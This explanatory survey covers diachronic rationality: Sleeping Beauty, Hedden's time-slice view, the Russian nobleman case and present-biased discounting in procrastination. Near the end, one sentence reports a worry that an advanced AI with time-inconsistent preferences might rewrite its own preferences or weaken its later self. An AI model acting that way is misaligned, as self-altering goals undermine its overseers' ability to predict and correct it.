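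Darrell Rowbottom instead argues that the couple can be criticized. He and his wife have a joint account, and each consults the other before making a large investment. He says it would be irrational for a couple who can easily talk to keep making bets that together lose them money.

Easwaran and Stern develop this into a general account, on which a group is under rational pressure to have coherent credences when its members share some value and can coordinate. In their example, the couple is buying dinner for that evening. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast, they have wasted money on a meal they both wanted to enjoy. In the car park, their disagreement does no harm because nothing they are doing depends on the weather.

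The account also applies when the shared aim is truth. Suppose two palaeontologists disagree about which end of a fossil spine the head belongs on, and each is 80 per cent confident of his own answer. A standard measure of inaccuracy squares the distance between each credence and the truth. Whoever is right, their total inaccuracy is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, but it would be 0.50 if both were 50 per cent confident. Colleagues on a joint project therefore have a reason to compromise that rivals who care only about their own accuracy lack.

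Time-slices of one person usually share goals and can coordinate through memory and intention. The bettor's Monday and Tuesday selves share a purse, and the Monday self can leave a note recording the figure 0.6. By Easwaran and Stern's standard, they should cohere. But if a person forgets what she learned last night, or her values change as drastically as Saul's did on the road to Damascus, her earlier and later selves may be no closer than two strangers. By this standard, then, conditionalization is not a universal norm.

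This seems the best explanation of why the couple's case is persuasive in some settings and not in others, but it doesn't fully answer Christensen. Easwaran and Stern fault the couple as a pair, but each spouse may still have acted reasonably on his or her own beliefs. Similarly, Hedden, who accepts only synchronic norms, could agree that the bettor's two selves lose money together and still deny that either is irrational.

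### Sleeping Beauty

In the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, two otherwise identical selves cannot pass on what they know. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday so that she cannot tell the two awakenings apart. Beauty knows all of this. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

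"Halfers" answer 1/2, because that was her credence on Sunday and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3. Adam Elga argued that if she learned it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, and that given tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. So the three possible awakenings are equally likely, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads.

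If the coin lands tails, Beauty's Monday self cannot send a message to her Tuesday self. If the two could talk, they would know that the coin had landed tails, because there are two of them. The thirder's answer also violates Reflection, because on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 and she is certain that it will be 1/3 the next day. Forgetting does not explain the violation, at least on Monday, when she has not yet forgotten anything.

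Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, argues that the source of the trouble is that she has lost track of time. He points out that the same puzzle arises for someone with a perfect memory who does not notice time passing, and who spends one round in the experiment after heads and two after tails. His analysis starts from complete histories, one for heads and one for tails, each with probability 1/2. An agent who wakes has to turn these into probabilities for moments within the histories, and there are two natural methods:

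- *Divide* each history's probability among the moments in it that she cannot tell apart. Heads on Monday gets 1/2, and the two tails awakenings share the other 1/2. This gives the halfer's answer.
- *Copy* each history's full probability to every such moment, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. Three awakenings with 1/2 each become three with 1/3 each, which gives the thirder's answer.

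The two methods agree for an agent who always knows what time it is, since each history then contains only one moment that could be the present. Halpern shows that dividing preserves a form of Reflection for any agent who does not forget, while copying does not always do so. Copying also has the startling result that, if heads had a probability of 0.99 but tails would bring 9,900 awakenings, Beauty would go to sleep almost certain of heads and wake up almost certain of tails.

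Even without a disagreement between the methods, losing track of time can make Reflection hard to apply. Halpern discusses a prisoner with two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, who does not know which is right. If a fair coin has landed heads, the light in his cell will go out at midnight. At 11:30 the light is still on. If the slower clock is right, the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, so for all he knows midnight has passed. The light is then some evidence for tails, and his credence in heads is 1/3. If the faster clock is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30, and his credence is still 1/2. His expected credence at 11:30 is therefore 5/12, although his current credence is 1/2. He has forgotten nothing and reasoned correctly. According to Halpern, he should trust every later belief he can identify, but he cannot identify "my belief at 11:30" because he will not know when it is 11:30.

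Dutch books don't settle the matter, because a bookmaker can make one against either answer. On Sunday, a halfer pays 15 dollars for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each awakening, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10. If it lands tails, she gains 15 but loses 10 twice. She loses 5 dollars either way. A thirder pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and agrees when she wakes to pay 20 for one that returns 30 on tails, which the bookmaker settles only once however often she wakes. She also loses 5 dollars either way. The halfer's waking bets count once per awakening and the thirder's count once per experiment, and a bettor cannot tell from her credence alone which way of counting is appropriate.

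Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, suspects that the two camps are answering different questions. If we ask what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes, the answer is 1/3. If we ask how her beliefs should develop from Sunday's, he thinks the answer is 1/2, because that is the waking credence she would expect on Sunday to be most accurate. This result depends on averaging the accuracy of her two awakenings after tails, since adding them would favour 1/3.

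One of Schwarz's reasons for averaging is that adding would sometimes make even an ideally rational agent violate Reflection. This won't persuade a thirder who already rejects Reflection in such cases. But if Schwarz is right on both questions, a belief that fits an earlier self's beliefs may not fit the present evidence, and Beauty cannot fit her beliefs to both.

### Choosing as one would have committed to choose

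Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets aside Beauty's credence and asks for the most she should pay for a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails. Someone offers her such a coupon each time she wakes.

Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a later decision if her later self will remember the commitment and have the same preferences. On Monday, Beauty cannot bind her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten the commitment, but on Sunday she can bind herself for both days. Armstrong concludes that when she wakes, she should make the choice she would have committed to on Sunday.

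What Sunday's self wants depends on how she values her later selves. Suppose all the money goes to a cause that they share. If she buys at price x, she gains 1 − x twice after tails and loses x once after heads, so the policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

and she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she instead cares about the average welfare of the selves who wake, the two gains after tails count as one. The policy is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should stop at half a pound. These are the prices one would expect from a thirder and a halfer, but Armstrong obtains both using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2.

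Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* extends this to agents who are not exact copies of each other and have no common earlier self to bind them. It relies on what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true if both hold it. If two identical Beauties believe they will decide alike, they will. If they believe they will decide differently, they will reason in the same way from that belief and still decide alike, which makes the belief false. An agent who follows the theory accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent who would do the same, and then maximizes expected value given that linking. A causal decision theorist would object that Monday's purchase does not cause Tuesday's. Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and does not claim that it is the ideal theory of choice.

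Armstrong's rule also shows that keeping an earlier self's beliefs is different from carrying out her plan. Suppose the selves share a cause and the coupon costs 0.60. On Sunday, the policy of buying is worth 0.10. Suppose also that each later self considers only the coupon in front of her. A thirder values it at about 0.67 and buys it, as Sunday's self wanted, although her credence violates Reflection. A halfer values it at 0.50 and refuses, although her credence in heads has not changed since Sunday. To carry out the plan, the halfer must take into account that after tails she buys twice. If the thirder also counted both purchases, she would pay up to 0.80, more than Sunday's self would have allowed.

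## A traveller who is copied, and the case for judging each time-slice alone

The Monday and Tuesday selves in the betting cases were the same woman. Conditionalization relies on this sameness, because it requires a person's new credences to fit their own earlier ones. Hedden asks what happens to this requirement when it is unclear whether an earlier and a later self are the same person.

In his main example, a woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body and vaporizes it, and two exact duplicates appear, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Each starts with the mental states Pre had. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

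Suppose Lefty sees dark clouds and wonders how confident she should be that it will rain. If she is Pre, conditionalization requires her to adopt the credence in rain that Pre had conditional on dark clouds. If she is not Pre, she is a new person with no earlier credences, and conditionalization allows her to start from any reasonable ones. So we would have to settle what personal survival consists in before we could say how confident Lefty should be about rain. Hedden finds this implausible and argues that we only need to know what evidence she has.

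One could try to repair the rule by replacing identity with psychological continuity, the relation that Derek Parfit thought mattered in such cases, since Lefty and Righty are both continuous with Pre. But continuity comes in degrees, and Hedden doubts that any formula could determine how much a partly continuous predecessor's credences should constrain one's own. He also asks why a predecessor's credences should be a constraint at all, since Lefty's psychological connection to an earlier mind is not evidence about rain.

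Hedden's second argument starts from a mild form of *internalism*, the view that being rational means believing and acting sensibly from one's own perspective. He takes a person's perspective to consist of her present mental states, so it excludes what she has completely forgotten just as it excludes what she never learned.

He illustrates this with a story by Frank Arntzenius. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will reach Shangri-La. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and as she arrives the guardians replace her memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. Suppose it lands heads, and on the road she sees the mountains and is certain of her route. Once she arrives, she has a memory that she would have had either way, so it seems her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to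 0.5. But she has learned nothing new about her route, so conditionalization requires her to stay certain. It would also require you to stay certain that you had spaghetti for dinner long after you had forgotten the meal.

### Two definitions

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* consists of two claims:

- *Synchronicity*: the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not directly depend on your attitudes at other times.
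- *Impartiality*: when we work out what attitudes you ought to have, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's.

The word "directly" allows for memory. What you believed last year can affect what you ought to believe now, but only through traces it has left in your present mental state. The copying case supports both claims, while the argument from internalism supports only Synchronicity.

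Sarah Moss's definition of *time-slice epistemology* also has two parts, but they differ from Hedden's. The first, which is close to Synchronicity, is that your mental states at a time determine what is rational for you at that time. The second is that all the fundamental facts about rationality are facts of this kind. Whether someone is a rational person, for instance, depends only on whether her opinions and actions at each time are rational at that time. Hedden accepts this second part too, though it is not one of his two claims. Several of his critics accept Synchronicity but reject Moss's second part.

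### Fitting beliefs to present evidence

If no norm links earlier beliefs to later ones, it may be hard to explain what is wrong with changing your opinions for no reason. Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between four interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without any new evidence. He compares Frank with a group of physicists who favour different interpretations from one another. We criticize Frank but not the group. Hedden explains this by the evidence they have, rather than by the more obvious difference that Frank is one person and they are many. Frank has the same evidence all day, whereas the physicists have different evidence from one another. If they had the same evidence, they too would have to agree.

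This explanation depends on a principle called *Uniqueness*, that any total body of evidence makes just one state of belief rational. Hedden's replacement for conditionalization, *Synchronic Conditionalization*, follows from it. If P is the one rational set of credences to have before any evidence, and Eₜ is all the evidence you have at time t, your credence in H at t should be

Pₜ(H) = P(H | Eₜ).

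The formula doesn't use your earlier credences, but it gives the same results as conditionalizing as long as you only gain evidence. If you have E₁ on Monday and learn E₂ on Tuesday, your credence on Tuesday should be P(H | E₁ and E₂), which is what you would get by conditionalizing Monday's credences on E₂. The two rules differ when you lose evidence. In Shangri-La, the traveller would seem to remember mountains whichever way she came, so her credence that she came through the mountains should be (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

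Uniqueness is controversial. Jurors who have heard the same trial often disagree, and Gideon Rosen takes this to show that reasonable people can respond differently to the same evidence. Hedden replies that jurors also bring different memories and background knowledge, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the everyday sense. Explaining what makes one set of starting credences the right one is harder. Hedden concedes that no short list of formal rules will identify it, and appeals instead to considerations like simplicity and explanatory power. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, complains that the resulting rule is nearly empty because it amounts to advice to have the credences one ought to have.

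Hedden also describes a fallback for people who reject Uniqueness. They could say that, at each moment, you ought not to be disposed to change your credences without new evidence. This forbids planning to make such a change, but it would permit an actual change that you were not disposed to make.

Both proposals are rules for single moments that are meant to produce roughly the pattern over time that a diachronic norm would require. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) challenges the most promising substitutes of this kind. Hedden can reply that he never wanted an exact match, because he thinks conditionalization is wrong where his rule departs from it, as in Shangri-La. But he does want a match in Frank's case, and it is not clear that he gets one.

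Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, raises the difficulty that Hedden needs Frank's evidence to stay the same while his beliefs change. If a person's evidence consists of what he believes, Frank's evidence changes whenever his beliefs do. The same may happen if it consists of what he knows, because wild changes of belief can destroy knowledge. And if it consists only of his present experiences, it can't support most of what anyone believes. Hedden says that his view is compatible with many accounts of evidence, but he doesn't show that any of them gives the right answer about Frank.

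### Losing evidence and discarding it

The new rule has an advantage over conditionalization because it does not make forgetting irrational. Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, argues that this also makes it too lenient. In Carr's example, a man with strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime reads a study that counts against them. His mind involuntarily discards it, and soon he has no beliefs about the study and is as confident as before. His confidence fits the evidence he still has, but Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality.

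Hedden's paper discusses a similar case, in which a prejudiced person selectively forgets whatever counts against a claim he wants to be true. While the prejudice remains, Hedden can call it irrational. Once it has gone, he thinks neither the person nor the belief need be irrational. He argues that if the prejudice had triggered a seizure that happened to destroy exactly the unwelcome evidence, we would not call the resulting belief irrational, and he sees no principled way to distinguish that case from the ordinary one. His rule does condemn ignoring evidence one still has. Losing evidence leaves a person worse off, but so does failing to be omniscient, which nobody thinks is irrational.

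Carr answers that "epistemic misfortune" is just a euphemism for falling short of an ideal. We accept believing every consequence of one's beliefs as an ideal, even though we don't expect anyone to meet it, and Carr would treat remembering the same way. Omniscience is different because rationality concerns how well someone gathers and keeps information, whatever her surroundings. Carr borrows Wolfgang Schwarz's example of a robot built to collect information in an unknown environment, which we would program not to throw information away.

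But even an ideal collector might sometimes give up information to get more. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. You see it land heads, while a colleague learns only whether it is fair. A device can replace your credences with hers, but you would lose the information that it landed heads. On Carr's squared-distance measure, your expected inaccuracy is 0.48 if you keep your credences and 0.275 if you take hers. If you had seen tails, which is better evidence that the coin is fair, you would do better to refuse. David Christensen used a case like this to argue against diachronic norms. Carr replies that it is a problem only for strict ones, and that we could instead require credences to change only in ways that maximize their expected accuracy.

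Hedden and Carr agree that the man who discards the study is worse off for it, but disagree about whether to call this a failure of rationality. Carr cares little about the word "rationality" and claims only that some epistemic ideals concern more than one time. Hedden's comparison with omniscience does not rule out such ideals.

### How a bad sequence can contain no irrational choice

In the chapter "Options and Diachronic Tragedy", Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, applies the same approach to action. One of his examples adapts Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman. At 20 the nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit 100,000 dollars at 60. He can sign a binding contract now to give 50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60, whether or not he signed, he will be able to give 50,000 to right-wing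 causes. If he makes both gifts, their effects will cancel out. He ranks the outcomes as follows:

| | At 20 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only to the left | 1st | 4th |
| Gives to neither | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives only to the right | 4th | 1st |

The younger man prefers to sign no matter what the older man will do, and the older man prefers to give to the right no matter what the younger man did. If each acts on his preference, the nobleman gives to both sides, although at both ages he would rather have given to neither. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, but both would do better if neither betrayed the other. Hedden thinks the bettor who loses money to the bookmaker is also in a prisoner's dilemma with herself.

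Philosophers have often inferred that the attitudes behind sequences like this must be irrational. In Hedden's reconstruction, they reason that the nobleman ought to sign, ought to give to the right at 60, and ought not to do both. He cannot meet all three requirements, and they hold that attitudes are irrational if they make it impossible to do everything one ought to do.

Hedden rejects the claim that the nobleman ought not to do both, because it applies "ought" to a sequence of actions. He argues that what a person rationally ought to do must be something she can do and believes to be under her control. It must also be the same for any two people with the same beliefs and desires. Suppose a hiker reaches a swollen creek. She is able to cross it, and that would be best, but she doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another way, or to expect her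 to wade in while expecting a hiker with the same mind but weaker legs to go home. Hedden concludes that a person's options are only the decisions she can make at the time. The nobleman can *decide* at 20 to give to the left and never to the right, but carrying this out also depends on what he does at 60.

Whether he chose irrationally therefore depends on what he believed about himself when he was young:

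- If he believed, correctly, that he would stick to whatever he decided, he should have decided to give to the left and never to the right. If he simply signed and left the other gift for later, that decision was irrational.
- If he believed this wrongly, he may have made that very decision and then reopened the question at 60. Both decisions were rational, given what he believed and wanted when he made them.
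- If he thought nothing he decided at 20 would affect what he did at 60, it was rational to sign, and at 60 it was rational to give to the right.

In the last two versions, he gives away 100,000 dollars to no effect without making a single irrational decision.

Hedden allows that some attitudes with such results are irrational. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple can end up paying for a series of swaps that leaves her with the pies she started with. He suggests that her preferences are irrational because she cannot have more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry and cherry than apple, and that the money she loses is only a symptom of this irrationality.

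Lenman reports that Hedden's later book, *Reasons Without Persons*, also defends a form of Uniqueness for preferences between complete possible worlds. If the nobleman's politics reflect such preferences, then at 20 or at 60 he has preferences he ought not to have. The fault would still lie in those preferences, not in his having changed.

### Reasoning and planning take time

Someone could agree that a person can only choose among present decisions and still want to assess more than decisions. Podgorski accepts, for the sake of argument, that your present mental states fix what you ought to believe now, but he denies that this leaves nothing else to assess. He compares the inference to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant the arrow occupies one position, so Zeno concluded that it never moves. But motion happens over an interval. Similarly, a person can disobey the order "Don't move!"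 over an interval but not at a single instant. Podgorski thinks some requirements of rationality are like this and govern processes such as reasoning. Internalism allows for them, because a person's mental states during an interval make up her perspective during that interval.

This also suggests an answer to the copying case. Suppose Pre begins a calculation in New York and Lefty finishes it in Los Angeles. We can ask whether the reasoning was good without first deciding whether Lefty is Pre, because the causal links between its steps make it one process.

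Podgorski argues that such links matter. One woman receives some evidence and reasons her way to a belief. A second receives the same evidence and starts the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning strikes her and she forgets it all. Elsewhere, lightning strikes a third woman and happens to leave her brain as if she were halfway through that reasoning, and she goes on to form the belief. Together, the second woman's states before the lightning and the third's after it match the first woman's moment for moment, but only the first woman formed a belief in response to her evidence.

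*There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Hlobil 2015) makes the argument without lightning. Suppose you believe that the lamp is off, that if the switch is up then the lamp is on, and that if the switch is not up then the lamp is off. You infer that the switch is not up. You might reason that if the switch were up, the lamp would be on, and it is off. That inference is valid. Or you might reason that the lamp is off, as it would be if the switch were not up. That is a fallacy, since a lamp can be off for other reasons. You start and finish with the same beliefs either way, but you have reasoned badly only in the second case.

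Hedden could say that the two final beliefs have different bases, and that a belief's basis is a fact about the present. Hlobil answers by imagining a demon who gives someone the conclusion, on the same bad basis, without any reasoning. That person has a badly based belief but has not committed a fallacy. In his book, Hedden also suggests that norms of reasoning are derivative, or belong to creatures with limited minds, since an ideal creature would believe what its evidence supports without reasoning. Hlobil replies that a derivative norm is still a norm. Lenman doubts that only the resulting beliefs matter, because someone could form all her beliefs at random and, by coincidence, always believe exactly what her evidence supports. Such a person, whom he calls Professor Lucky, is surely not rational.

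Hedden's best defence is to limit his claim to what a person ought to believe, which he regards as a more fundamental question than whether she believes it for good reasons. On this view, Professor Lucky believes what she ought to, but something else is wrong with her. This protects Synchronicity, but it makes Moss's second part harder to accept, because a full account of rationality would also have to cover how people reach their beliefs.

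Plans raise a similar problem. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm, a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Suppose you decided in March to spend August in Lisbon but have not chosen how to get there. Leaving this open is fine today and may be fine on most other days, but if you always leave it open you will never arrive. Snedegar also explores how a purely synchronic theory might handle this. Such a theory could require, for instance, that at every moment you intend to settle the details in time. But you could have that intention every day and never act on it, and the synchronic theorist would have to find a particular day on which you went wrong.

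### Why there seem to be norms over time

Even someone convinced that rationality applies only to each time-slice alone may feel that some sequences of choices are foolish, such as paying a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) stays neutral on whether there are diachronic norms, which govern how a person's attitudes or choices fit together over time, and asks why such sequences seem irrational if there are none.

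He compares two game shows. In one, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a 50-dollar voucher in box B. A moment later you change your mind and take box A without the voucher. In the other show, you prefer a ranch holiday to a cruise. The ranch holiday is in box B unless a die has landed on six, so you put the voucher in box B. The die did land on six, and you take box A. Only the first case looks irrational, although in both you would have done better to put the voucher in box A, and in both it may have been reasonable to put it in box B. In the first, that was reasonable as long as you thought you were no more than 50 per cent likely to change your mind.

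Doody's explanation is that you could have hidden your mistake in the first show by taking box B, because everyone would have assumed that you had wanted the beach all along. In the second show, the audience knows the odds and has seen where you put the voucher, so they can tell that you lost a bet whatever you do. Doody argues that people depend on cooperation and that nobody wants a partner who is fickle or often loses bets. We have therefore come to want, for its own sake, to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about what we have done. Someone who passes up an easy chance to protect that story may be making a synchronic mistake by failing to do what best serves her present desires.

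The evolutionary part of this account is speculative, as Doody says, though he cites psychological evidence that people care about seeming consistent even in private. The account may explain why we disapprove of the banana trader, but it doesn't explain Hlobil's example, because the person who reasons badly about the lamp ends up with the same belief as the person who reasons well, and so has no visible mistake to hide.

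### Dealing with one's other selves

On Hedden's view, a person can still take her other selves into account as she would other people, by predicting what they will do. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, is invited to write an article. It would be best if she accepted and wrote it, and worst if she accepted and did not. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10 and −10, declining is worth 0, and her credence that she will write the article if she accepts is 0.2. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so she should decline, as she would on behalf of an unreliable colleague. Hedden allows that we may criticize her for being unable to control her later self, but not for declining.

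She can also learn from her other selves. Hedden replaces the reflection principle with a rule of deferring to anyone you believe to be rational and to have more evidence than you. A weather forecaster or a later self who has read the test results may qualify, but a later self who is drunk does not.

If she can *bind* a later self, she may have good reason to. The nobleman at 20 would gladly sign a second contract that stopped him from giving to the right, since that would secure his first choice, though it would give the man of 60 his last choice. Hedden thinks that any concern we ought to have for our later selves should already be part of our present preferences, and he does not add a separate requirement to avoid prisoner's dilemmas with oneself.

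*Cooperation* is harder to arrange. Two prisoners who could make a binding agreement would both keep silent, and the two noblemen would both gain by agreeing to give to neither side. But the older man isn't there to agree when the younger one decides. If the younger man holds back, he has to trust the older one to do the same, and at 60 the older man's first choice will be to give to the right. The younger man could remove that risk with a contract that binds his later self, but if he could do that, he would do better by his own values to use the contract to get his first choice and give to the left.

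## A saver who keeps postponing, and the economics of multiple selves

The Russian nobleman came into conflict with himself because his politics changed, but a person whose tastes stay the same can have similar trouble just because time passes. Leo keeps his savings in an account that pays no interest. Moving them to a better one would take an afternoon of tedious paperwork, which would reduce his enjoyment by 10 units that day and bring him a benefit worth 12 units the next day. On Monday he thinks Tuesday would be a good day to do it, but on Tuesday he would rather do it on Wednesday.

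Strotz traced such conflicts to the way people discount the future, or give less weight to what will happen later. The weight can depend on the date itself or on how far away it is. If Leo values champagne more on 26 September because it is his birthday, the extra weight belongs to the date and will not change as the day approaches. If he gives the champagne little weight because it is still months away, the weight will rise as September gets closer, and his plans may change too.

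Suppose an agent gives weight λ(d) to enjoyment that is d days away. On Monday, he compares Wednesday with Thursday using λ(2) and λ(3). On Tuesday, he compares the same two days using λ(1) and λ(2). He can count on making the same tradeoff both times only if λ(3)/λ(2) = λ(2)/λ(1). For his plans to survive whatever the days and the options, every ratio of this kind must equal the same constant k. If enjoyment today has a weight of 1, this means that

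λ(d) = kᵈ.

This is *exponential discounting*, in which each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Strotz showed that only this way of discounting delay guarantees that someone who keeps reconsidering his plan will keep confirming it.

The alternative that behavioural economists use most often departs from exponential discounting in only one place, between now and everything later. If uₜ is the agent's enjoyment on day t, then on that day he values a course of events at

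Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. An agent whose β is below 1 has *present bias*. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used this formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants, according to Ericson and Laibson's *Intertemporal Choice* (2018). Laibson and others later applied it to the successive selves of one person.

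Let Leo's β be 0.7 and his δ be 1, so that he has present bias but no other impatience. On Monday, both the cost and the benefit of doing the paperwork on Tuesday are in the future, so he values the task at 0.7 × (−10) + 0.7 × 12 = +1.4. On Tuesday the cost is immediate, so he values the task at −10 + 0.7 × 12 = −1.6. The same reversal happens for any task with an immediate cost c and a later benefit b if b > c > βb. For Leo, 12 > 10 > 8.4.

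Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated an average β of about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. A β of 0.7 is therefore close to the average for rewards other than money. The two averages should differ because the formula is about when people enjoy things, and someone who receives money today need not spend it today. Leo postpones the paperwork if his β is below 10/12, or about 0.83, so he would postpone it with the average β for other rewards but not with the average for money.

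### Why learning is not the cause

Unlike the patient with the test result, Leo gets no new evidence between Monday and Tuesday. He already knew on Monday that the burden of the paperwork would be 10 and the benefit 12.

He also lacks the patient's fixed way of valuing outcomes. He gives the effort of Tuesday's paperwork a weight of 0.7 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. He uses the same formula every day, but the formula refers to "now", so its ranking of the same two courses of action can change from day to day.

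But learning can produce choices that look like Leo's. Suppose a man with no present bias is owed money by someone who may go bankrupt. He thinks the debtor is equally likely to be reliable, with no chance of going bankrupt, or shaky, with a 50 per cent chance each day. If the debtor offers him 100 euros today or 125 tomorrow, he takes the 100, because he has only a 75 per cent chance of receiving the 125, which makes it worth about 94. If the choice is between 100 tomorrow and 125 the day after, he prefers to wait for the 125, because the debtor has a 75 per cent chance of still being solvent tomorrow and a 62.5 per cent chance the day after, which makes the two offers worth 75 and about 78.

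Like Leo, he seems impatient today and patient about the future, but tomorrow he will still want to wait. If the debtor is solvent then, the man will be two-thirds confident that he is reliable, and the chance of his lasting another day will be five in six. The 125 euros will be worth about 104, which is more than the 100 he could have at once. Ericson and Laibson cite several such models, in which uncertainty about a risk makes people's discounting look present-biased although their earlier and later selves agree. To find out whether someone is like Leo, we have to see whether he changes his mind about the same choice when the day comes, since asking him on one day about different delays isn't enough.

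### Naive, sophisticated and committed savers

What Leo does about his paperwork depends on how well he can predict himself. If he is *naive*, he believes his later selves will want to follow his current plan. Every day he values doing the paperwork today at −1.6 and doing it tomorrow at +1.4, so he sincerely plans to do it tomorrow and never does.

If he is *sophisticated*, he knows that he will feel the same way tomorrow. He still won't do the paperwork in this case, because doing it today is always worth −1.6 to him and never doing it is worth 0. He can only choose among the plans he will actually keep, which Strotz called *consistent planning*.

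A sophisticated Leo will look for a way to commit himself. On Monday he would give up as much as 1.4 units of enjoyment for a device that forced him to do the paperwork on Tuesday. A large enough penalty for postponing would also work. Tuesday's self would have to lose more than 1.6 units if he felt the penalty at once, or more than about 2.3 if he felt it a day later, because he discounts everything in the future. A naive Leo would give up nothing for such a device, because he expects to do the paperwork without one.

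Many people may be somewhere in between, aware that they will be tempted but not how much. Suppose Leo believes that his β will be 0.8 on Tuesday. He then expects to value the paperwork at −10 + 0.8 × 12 = −0.4, and concludes that an immediate penalty of 0.5 will be enough. But on Tuesday his β is its usual 0.7, and he would rather pay 0.5 than do something he values at −1.6. He pays the penalty and still has the paperwork to do, so he would have been better off not trying to commit himself.

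Strotz also considered changing the discounting itself. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing what is close at hand, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted exponentially. He thought this training changes some people's tastes, while others learn only to act consistently and have occasional lapses, such as binges and extravagances. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, worry that an advanced AI with preferences like Leo's might rewrite those preferences or deliberately weaken its later self, which would make its behaviour hard to predict.

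### Games between successive selves

When a task has a deadline or its costs vary from day to day, a sophisticated person's best choice today depends on what she will do tomorrow, which depends on what she will do the day after. Economists treat this as a game in which each day's self is a separate player who controls only that day's choice. They solve it by starting with the last player and working backwards.

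In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a student who has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be better if she has a whole day for it. But she also wants to watch sport on television, and the games get better as the weekend goes on. She gives up the game immediately, while the reward for the paper comes later. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1.

| | Write on Friday | Write on Saturday | Write on Sunday |
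|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Later reward | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Value to Friday's self | −3 + 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Value to Saturday's self | | −8 + 9 = 1 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

1. On Sunday, the student has to write the paper if she hasn't done so yet.
2. On Saturday, writing at once is worth 1 to her and leaving it to Sunday is worth 2.5, so she would leave it.
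3. On Friday, she would most like to write on Saturday. If she is sophisticated, she knows that waiting would really mean writing on Sunday, which is worth 2.5. Writing at once is worth 3, so she writes on Friday.

A naive student expects to write on Saturday, puts it off twice, and has to miss Sunday's game. A student with no present bias would write on Saturday, when the reward exceeds the cost by the most. The sophisticated student writes on Friday night, earlier than someone with no self-control problem, so an observer might never guess that she was prone to procrastination.

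Sophistication helps her, but it can do harm when the reward is immediate. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a coupon to see one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, and his β is again 0.5. On the third Saturday he would take the 8, since waiting for the last film would be worth only 6.5. Knowing this, he would take the 5 on the second Saturday, since waiting for the 8 would be worth only 4. He therefore takes the 3 on the first Saturday, since waiting for the 5 is worth only 2.5. A naive person expects to wait for the best film but takes the 8 on the third Saturday.

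Even a slight bias can have this effect. If each week's film over a year is one per cent better than the last, a sophisticated viewer with a β of 0.98 would still always rather see this week's film than next week's, which is worth only 0.98 × 1.01, or about 0.99, times as much to him. Since he expects to give in next week if he waits, he uses the coupon in the first week, although the film 52 weeks later would be about 68 per cent better. A naive viewer with the same β would wait until two weeks before the end. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in general, a small present bias can badly hurt only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate, and only naive people when costs are immediate.

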